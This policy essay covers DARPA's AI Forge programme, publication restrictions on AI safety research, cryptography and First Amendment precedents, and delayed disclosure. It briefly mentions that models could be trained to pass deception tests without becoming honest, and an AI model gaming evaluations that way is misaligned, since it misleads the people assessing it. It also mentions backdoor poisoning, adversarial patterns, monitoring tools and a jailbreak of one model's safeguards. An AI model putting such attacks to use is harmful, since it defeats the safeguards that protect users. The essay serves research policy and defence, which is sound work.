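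In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked universities about their interests and facilities, and received nearly 130 responses. The planned projects would last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shared a launch letter from the programme manager, Matthew Marge, with the AI alignment community. The post described the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. The letter covered the funding, research areas and deadline, but not publication.

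The universities will sign their agreements with a nonprofit called Riverside Research, not with DARPA. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, says on its *About AI Forge* page that a council chooses the projects and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each university. Riverside may have to pass on conditions from its own agreement with DARPA, which it can't waive by itself.

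DARPA repeats NSDD-189's commitment to openness in its current guidance on grants and cooperative agreements. An AI Forge team can cite this guidance as evidence of DARPA's general policy, but the team will work under a subcontract, which still needs suitable wording of its own. The contracting office would also have to certify that the subcontracted work is fundamental research.

### The first cycle's terms, compared with DoD's guidance

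AI Forge's most encouraging term is that every project must meet a fundamental-research requirement. This is stricter than in GARD, where DARPA expected fundamental research but could also choose other work. The requirement should favour publication, because DoD's memoranda leave officials few grounds for restricting fundamental research.

NSF's *AI Forge* calls the research "foundational" and "precompetitive". These words describe how general the research is and how far it is from commercial products, but neither has the legal effect of "fundamental". A university should make sure that its subcontract uses the word "fundamental".

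GovSignals has posted answers to universities' questions on teams, forms, budgets and licences, but none covers prepublication review. A clause requiring approval to publish in Riverside's draft would have to match the solicitation, so a university should compare the two before it signs.

In a question about facilities for fundamental research, DARPA asked each university whether it could support research involving controlled unclassified information (CUI) and whether it could support classified research. If DARPA meant that the fundamental research itself might involve such information, the question conflicts with DoD's guidance that fundamental research cannot involve covered defense information. DARPA may instead have wanted to know which universities could continue the work later in a restricted programme. The question would still matter for publication, because a team might be asked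 to move its most useful results into the follow-on project before writing them up.

The later answers fit the guidance better. GovSignals lists only basic safeguards, equivalent to the lowest level of DoD's cybersecurity programme, and a university may apply before they are fully in place. These safeguards do not suggest that DARPA expects CUI. Under another answer, data covered by a university's privacy agreement is not CUI for that reason alone, which helps teams that study people. Applicants must still explain any need to run their own secure computing environment, so the programme allows for more sensitive projects.

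**Software licences.** In June DARPA preferred liberal open-source licences, such as the MIT License, and told universities that could not accept shared intellectual property not to respond. The first-cycle answers encourage Apache 2.0 and allow equally permissive licences with the government's approval. Apache 2.0 lets anyone who receives code copy it and pass it on, so if Riverside gave a team's code to an AI company in the forum, the licence would let the company post it online immediately.

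This makes an approval clause on the same code hard to justify, and a university could say so in negotiations. An open licence is also good evidence that the team intends to publish, which it needs for the fundamental-research exclusion in the export rules. But the licence does not protect papers or oblige anyone to make the code public. DARPA described the purpose as sharing among forum participants, so openly licensed code could still stay inside the forum.

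Only US citizens and permanent residents can be principal investigators or co-principal investigators. In June, DARPA had expected to apply this limit to other key research staff too. According to GovSignals, a researcher on an H-1B work visa can now be the technical lead. Every foreign participant, including a permanent resident, must submit a signed form justifying their participation, complete a DARPA form and upload two identity documents. They need approval before they take part in the pitch phase, when teams present their proposals.

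These terms are hard to reconcile with DoD's guidance against limits on foreign researchers and DARPA's statement that its fundamental-research awards have no citizenship requirements. The published answers do not cite a statute, regulation or executive order that would justify an exception. The terms also depend on nationality, unlike DoD's research-security matrix.

DARPA could fairly argue that the results are open under the export rules because the limit on principal investigators affects who leads a project, not who sees the results. The approval requirement is a greater problem because it lets the government keep a foreign student off the project, and a limit on foreign participants can suspend the export exclusion. If the work uses only public models, the team may not need a licence anyway, but a careful university would still ask for written confirmation that approved participants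 can share unpublished results with foreign colleagues.

The approval delay could matter as much as the legal question. The projects last 12 months, and changes to the team after the award need approval. If approving a postdoc from Germany takes two months, the postdoc misses a sixth of the project.

Universities and military academies can apply, but national laboratories cannot take part, and an independent safety nonprofit could join only as a partner. This restriction may help with publication, because DoD's presumption of openness for applied research covers work on campus but not a nonprofit partner's share. GovSignals lists West Point among the participating institutions, and coauthors there who work for DoD would probably need a review.

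In the first cycle, teams get access to models and computing power through the cloud and do not host the models themselves. This suits research that examines a system's behaviour from outside, but an interpretability team that needs a model's internal activations might have to use an open-weight model instead.

### Which AI Forge findings are likely to be open

The challenges in DARPA's report are broad enough that a university could propose either an ordinary academic project or one about a particular military system. Four of the interpretability and robustness challenges illustrate the difference.

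| Challenge | Project likely to be open | Project likely to face restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions | Trace errors in a public language model | Predict when a drone's targeting model will fail |
| Explain failures that develop over many steps | Study recorded runs of a public AI agent | Study logs from a military planning system |
| Resist poisoned training data | Plant and remove backdoors in public models | Measure how much bad data would corrupt a model in service |
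| Measure robustness credibly | Build a public benchmark | Test a particular system before officials certify it |

The research methods in the two columns could be almost identical, but the projects in the right-hand column are more useful to a military sponsor and more likely to reveal how a system performs. DARPA wants interpretability methods that it can measure with "mission-relevant benchmarks" and robustness tests credible enough to support decisions about certification and deployment. A team could meet both goals with realistic public data, but its proposal should explain how, because an evaluator might otherwise assume that only military data would be realistic enough.

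For its challenge on failures over many steps, DARPA asks for tools that monitor deployed systems, trace a failure back to an earlier cause and keep records that others can verify. Suppose a university develops such a tool with a public agent that books travel, and an agency in the forum offers logs from its planning software, in which an early mistake about a unit's location led to a bad plan three hours later. The logs would make a much more convincing case study, but they might contain CUI, and the failure itself might be sensitive.

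As with marked drone footage, it is safer if the agency's own staff run the tool on the logs and the university's paper covers only the travel experiment. Such offers are likely, because GovSignals lists US Cyber Command, US Special Operations Command and the armed services among the sponsors. The forum is partly meant to bring researchers into closer contact with these sponsors.

Data poisoning is easier to study openly. DARPA notes that a very small number of manipulated files can plant a backdoor in a large model, and it wants methods that limit the damage even if nobody finds the files. A team can create its own poisoned files, train a public model on them and release everything. TrojAI did something similar for years. The work would become more sensitive if the team tested whether someone had already poisoned a model the government uses.

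### The second cycle and the first results

GovSignals' *AI Forge* shows that the first cycle had closed by late August, and it listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes at that time. The lack of outcomes is not evidence for or against openness, because no research had started. Projects run for a year and end with a demonstration to the council, so most of the papers should appear in late 2027 or later.

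It is also unclear what will count as a published outcome. GovSignals describes the platform as a secure workspace that will hold information about projects, discussions and results. An outcome could be published only to the universities, companies and agencies in the forum. Under the EAR, and for most safety researchers, only unrestricted public access would count as publication.

The second cycle has nine challenges, down from 15, and adds AI assurance as a research area. GovSignals lists two challenges on interpretability, which involve predicting emerging failures and determining what caused them. The two on robustness involve protecting missions against adversaries who adapt and restoring secure operation after an attack. These descriptions are closer to military operations than the first cycle's challenges on scaling up interpretability or creating common benchmarks. They may encourage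 teams to propose work on specific military systems, though they don't change the legal test for fundamental research.

The second-cycle page gives no award terms, and on 25 November it still listed a schedule as due on 23 October. The first cycle's answers on licences, foreign researchers and safeguards may therefore not apply again.

### What the publication record leaves out

The public tools and datasets from GARD and TrojAI show that defense and intelligence agencies can support open research on attacks against AI. Outsiders cannot calculate how often those agencies stopped researchers from publishing, because they can see only the papers that came out, not how many were submitted for approval or how many were refused.

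If a programme produces 50 public papers, its reviewers may have approved every paper they received or refused another 50, and the public record would look the same. It would also look the same if reviewers had approved a paper only after the authors removed its most important table, unless the authors mentioned the change.

A count of papers blocked from publication would miss restrictions that take effect before a paper is written. Under GARD's terms, DARPA could ask applicants to change a project until it qualified as fundamental research. Such changes protected the freedom to publish the remaining work, but could also remove a sensitive question from the project. Other researchers may avoid such questions from the start, or decide not to apply.

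Missing papers can also have innocent explanations. The experiments may have failed, a conference may have rejected the work, or the student who did it may have taken a job at a company. Treating every gap in GARD's or SABER's publication record as censorship would overestimate the problem.

DARPA could provide better evidence, without disclosing anything sensitive, by publishing each year how many release requests it approved, changed and refused, and the typical waiting time. Its Public Release Center already receives a form for each request. The Corson panel wanted something similar in 1982.

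AI Forge may be easier to check than the earlier programmes because it expects its projects to use open-source licences. If DARPA names the projects it funds, outsiders can check a year after each one ends whether it has produced a paper and a public code repository. If a repository is missing, other researchers would know which team to ask, though its absence would not prove that anyone had blocked its release.

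## Arguments over withholding unclassified safety findings

When a project's code is never published, the researchers themselves may have decided to withhold it. Safety researchers have argued for years about which findings they should publish, and an official who wants to restrict an unclassified result can use some of their arguments. But officials mostly worry about foreign adversaries, while many safety researchers also worry that AI companies could use a discovery to build more powerful models before anyone knows how to control them.

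### Publishing a weakness in a working system

Suppose a team finds a printed pattern that hides a truck from an object detector used in both delivery robots and military drones. An attacker can print the pattern the day the paper appears. The detector's owners have to retrain it, test it and update every machine, which could take months, and they may find that no defense works. This is a strong reason to withhold the pattern, but a weaker one to withhold the whole paper.

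On the other hand, owners can't repair a flaw they don't know about. If the team tells only the drone's manufacturer, the delivery robots and any other product built on the same detector stay vulnerable. Secrecy also prevents others from checking the work. They might find that the pattern fails outside the team's laboratory, or that the manufacturer's repair stops this pattern but not a slightly different one.

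The case for withholding a safety finding depends largely on whether attackers would find the flaw anyway. If a detector is public, anyone can search for patterns that fool it, so the flaw may not stay secret for long. The case is stronger for a flaw in a drone's own software, because outsiders can't easily run experiments on it and a single owner can fix it.

### Interpretability and faster AI progress

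Interpretability papers rarely give anyone an attack to copy. The usual worry is that understanding a model helps people build stronger ones. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, describes three ways this could happen:

- A finding directly shows how to improve a model.
- A finding gives someone else the idea for an improvement.
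- Interpretability tools speed up ordinary development, for example by showing whether training has taught a model a particular concept.

The post's two authors knew of no case in which making a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. But they knew of two papers on improving models that cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation. Induction heads are parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. One of the papers proposed H3, a design that needs less computing than a standard model to handle long texts.

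*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a broader example, arguing that years of studying attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate words to one another, have produced numerous fundamental improvements. Much of that study was informal, and people who wanted better models would probably have done it anyway. So interpretability research can improve capabilities, but neither source shows that publishing safety research has sped up AI progress by much.

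The 2023 post suggests, however, that interpretability may have been harmless only because it was not yet very good, since a tool's value for safety and its value for capabilities probably rise together. One contributor, Lucius, thought real understanding would let someone write a program as good as the early language model GPT-2 by hand, without training it. He expected that much insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains.

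Neel Nanda, who has led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, agreed that better tools would help both safety and capabilities, but was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis". He wanted a large field that included academics, and thought research harmful enough to hide was usually not worth doing. Nate Soares wanted researchers to share findings freely among themselves but keep them from everyone else until people understood intelligence well enough to use the findings wisely.

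Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, and commenters drew opposite conclusions from this. One argued that publishing must help interpretability more, since a small field gains a lot from each new researcher. Another replied that improving models is easier than understanding them, so the larger capabilities group would get more out of any shared finding. Nobody in the discussion had data to settle the question.

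Withholding findings also hurts students and other newcomers, who can't learn from documents that circulate among friends and who need public papers to get jobs and useful criticism. A commenter who supervises students at the University of Melbourne said that academics will publish something anyway, and preferred that it be interpretability work rather than capabilities work.

The worry about capabilities does little to justify restrictions by defense agencies. If DARPA kept an interpretability result from the public but shared it with American AI companies, it would help the developers whose speed worries these researchers. A restriction like that makes sense only as a way to slow a foreign rival, and it would work only if nobody abroad published the same finding.

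### The cryptography precedent

American cryptographers had a similar dispute with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to the Corson report, describes how it began. In 1977 Joseph Meyer warned an engineering society that presenting papers on encryption at its symposium might violate arms export law. Meyer turned out to work for the NSA, though a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would defend them if the government brought a case. The government never brought one.

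After George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device's principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason, no end date and no information about how to appeal. It withdrew the order in June 1978, after protests.

The NSA also tried to use research funding to limit publication. In 1980 it told NSF that publishing the likely results of two proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would seriously harm national security. It suggested that the two researchers talk to the NSA about funding instead. NSF funded both proposals. Adleman's grant required him to give NSF any result that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days before publishing it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording and negotiated different terms. MIT already sent its cryptography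 papers to the NSA, but at the same time as it sent them to other experts.

The NSA asked Congress for a law limiting what cryptographers could publish but did not get one, according to The Encryption Compendium. A study group that included academics and the NSA's general counsel proposed a voluntary system instead. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the NSA could ask for changes or a delay. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee or ignore the request. Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent warning that the voluntary system could become compulsory.

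By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about only two. Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with how those concerns were resolved, but the papers came only from authors who chose to take part. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper could reach a journal's reviewers before the agency had read it. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that review clauses in grants and NSA checks on conference papers had both caused conflict with academics.

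Outsiders can't test the NSA's prediction about Adleman and Rivest, because any intelligence the agency lost would be secret. The benefits of open cryptography are easy to see, since published encryption methods now protect online banking and shopping. Wallerstein anticipated this, noting that foreign agents might tamper with commercial data and that businesses would need strong encryption to stop them, so too much secrecy could itself damage national security. Robustness research can likewise benefit civilians, because a method that protects a military classifier can also protect a hospital's.

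Cryptography's review system would be hard to copy in AI. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency understood all of those papers. NeurIPS alone now accepts thousands of papers a year, and no agency could judge each one in time. Voluntary review might still work for a narrow group of papers, such as those describing attacks on particular military systems.

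### What the First Amendment protects

Award terms don't bind researchers who take no government money. The government would need some other legal power to stop them from publishing, and the First Amendment limits how it can use that power. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that block speech before publication.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a law that would let the government classify AI research done outside government. They support some restrictions but conclude that enforcing such a law would be a prior restraint. Under the test from the Pentagon Papers case, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a court did block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and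 Scher doubt that predictions about AI would meet the test without hard evidence of harm.

The main cases about computer code came out of the cryptography dispute. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share its source code or the paper describing it. Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that a trial court ruled in Bernstein's favour on both. An appeals court agreed about the source code, because cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government settled before they ruled, so *Bernstein* is influential but has no legal force.

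In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The ruling is binding only in the four states that the Sixth Circuit covers. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

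A safety team's paper should have strong protection, and its readable training code probably has some protection too. A script that only generates attacks would be easier to regulate.

Model weights are harder to defend as speech. Rozenshtein compares them to object code, because even an expert can't read billions of numbers and the main purpose of weights is to make a machine do something. Mark and Scher agree. Rozenshtein also considers whether weights might deserve protection as scientific data, but objects that people mostly use them to run the model. This objection is less convincing for a sparse autoencoder, because researchers use its weights mainly to study another model. An interpretability team might therefore have a better claim than a company releasing a chatbot, though it would have no precedent to cite.

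The argument became more urgent in 2026. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that much of the AI industry signed an open letter in July against limits on open-weight models. In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects AI output because people have a right to receive information and developers make editorial choices about training data and safeguards. Those choices also shape a model's weights, so a court that accepted this reasoning might extend it to the weights.

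In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. According to Mark and Scher, courts generally expect a system that licenses speech to have clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. DoD's disclosure clause sets no standard for refusing and no deadline for answering, so the government probably could not impose it on everyone.

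The government has no general licensing system for AI models. President Trump's 2026 executive order rejected mandatory licensing or preclearance for publishing them, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). But the June export directive to Anthropic took two models offline. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that no coherent legal framework governs when officials may use this power.

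### Limits that researchers accept with the money

A team that signs an award with an approval clause is in a weaker position than Bernstein was, because it agreed to the limit and could have turned the money down. Frank Snepp lost his case for much the same reason.

A university does not give up every right by signing a contract. In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal trial court struck down a contract clause that let a health agency block the release of preliminary results from artificial-heart research. The decision does not bind other courts, and a judge might be more cautious about drone research. But a university can cite the decision, along with NSDD-189, when negotiating.

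If one university accepts a contract clause requiring approval before publication, a privately funded nonprofit can still study the same public model and publish the same finding. A limit on everyone would stop the nonprofit too, leaving nobody to check the government's claim that the finding was dangerous.

### The life-sciences policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) restricts dangerous unclassified biology research through funding. It bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and could seriously harm society.

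If a project might produce a dangerous result, an independent body reviews it before the award and should normally answer within 90 days. The researchers must follow a plan to reduce the risk, which can limit what they share and require advance notice to journals. Anyone who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy mostly controls which experiments take place and has lighter rules on publication. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and the policy suggests that journals consider stricter review. ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness office, says the policy is not meant to impede publishing basic or applied research. Still, a plan that limited what researchers could report would be hard to reconcile with NSDD-189, because the policy rests on an executive order rather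 than a statute.

In a 2023 post, safety researcher Stephen Casper suggested that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. An outside review before a project starts would also be fairer to a doctoral student than refusing permission to publish after three years of work.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways, though. The biology policy applies to work with biological agents and lists the outcomes that make such work dangerous. Some scientists who support tighter rules still fear its wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). An AI version would be vaguer, because the danger of an attack depends on who uses the system it targets. A pattern that fools a detector could be harmless when published and become a military problem a year later if the Army bought that detector.

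Dangerous work on a virus requires a suitable laboratory and the virus itself, while a student can repeat many AI experiments on a rented computer. The biological work most like AI research is purely computational, and the policy does not ban it unless a listed foreign entity is involved, even when the research designs new biological agents.

Developers can often repair a model within weeks of learning about a flaw, much faster than a population can become immune to a new virus. Publishing a repairable flaw therefore does more good than publishing findings about a new virus, though the two cases look more alike when no repair exists.

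### Delayed and partial disclosure

Researchers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Approach | When it works best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a repair, then publish | One developer can update every copy | Users don't know about the flaw in the meantime |
| Publish the method but not the details of a particular system | The method also works on public models | Readers can't check the result on the real system |
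| Publish a test's design and scores but keep some questions private | Developers might train their models on the questions | Outsiders can't look for errors in them |
| Share the finding only with trusted researchers | It might greatly speed up capabilities | Newcomers and critics never see it |

Delaying publication works well when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can update it. For example, less than three weeks after Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked it. Delay helps less with an open-weight model, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

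The team should set a publication date at the start and publish then, whether or not a repair is ready. Without a fixed date, a developer embarrassed by the flaw could keep asking for more time.

Leaving a system's details out of a paper protects that system only if the published method doesn't easily carry over to it. If a drone's detector is a slightly modified version of a public one, a pattern that fools the public detector may also fool the drone's. The research team could ask the drone's owner to test this privately before the paper appears. If the pattern works, the owner has a reason to ask for a delay, and the team has learned something important that it may not be able to publish.

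The 2023 post warns that developers could train models to pass published tests for deception without making the models honest. This reason for keeping some test questions private has little to do with military secrecy. TrojAI's organisers hid their test models for a similar reason but still published the scores.

Sharing findings only with a trusted group is the hardest approach to carry out. The 2023 post recommends it for work with high potential to advance capabilities. It treats tools that only detect something inside a model, and further examples of a known mechanism, as low-risk. When a commenter asked how a trusted group would work across several organisations, the person proposing one could suggest nothing better than keeping findings within a single research group. A trusted group with foreign members would also have to check the export rules before sharing a finding that nobody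 plans to publish.
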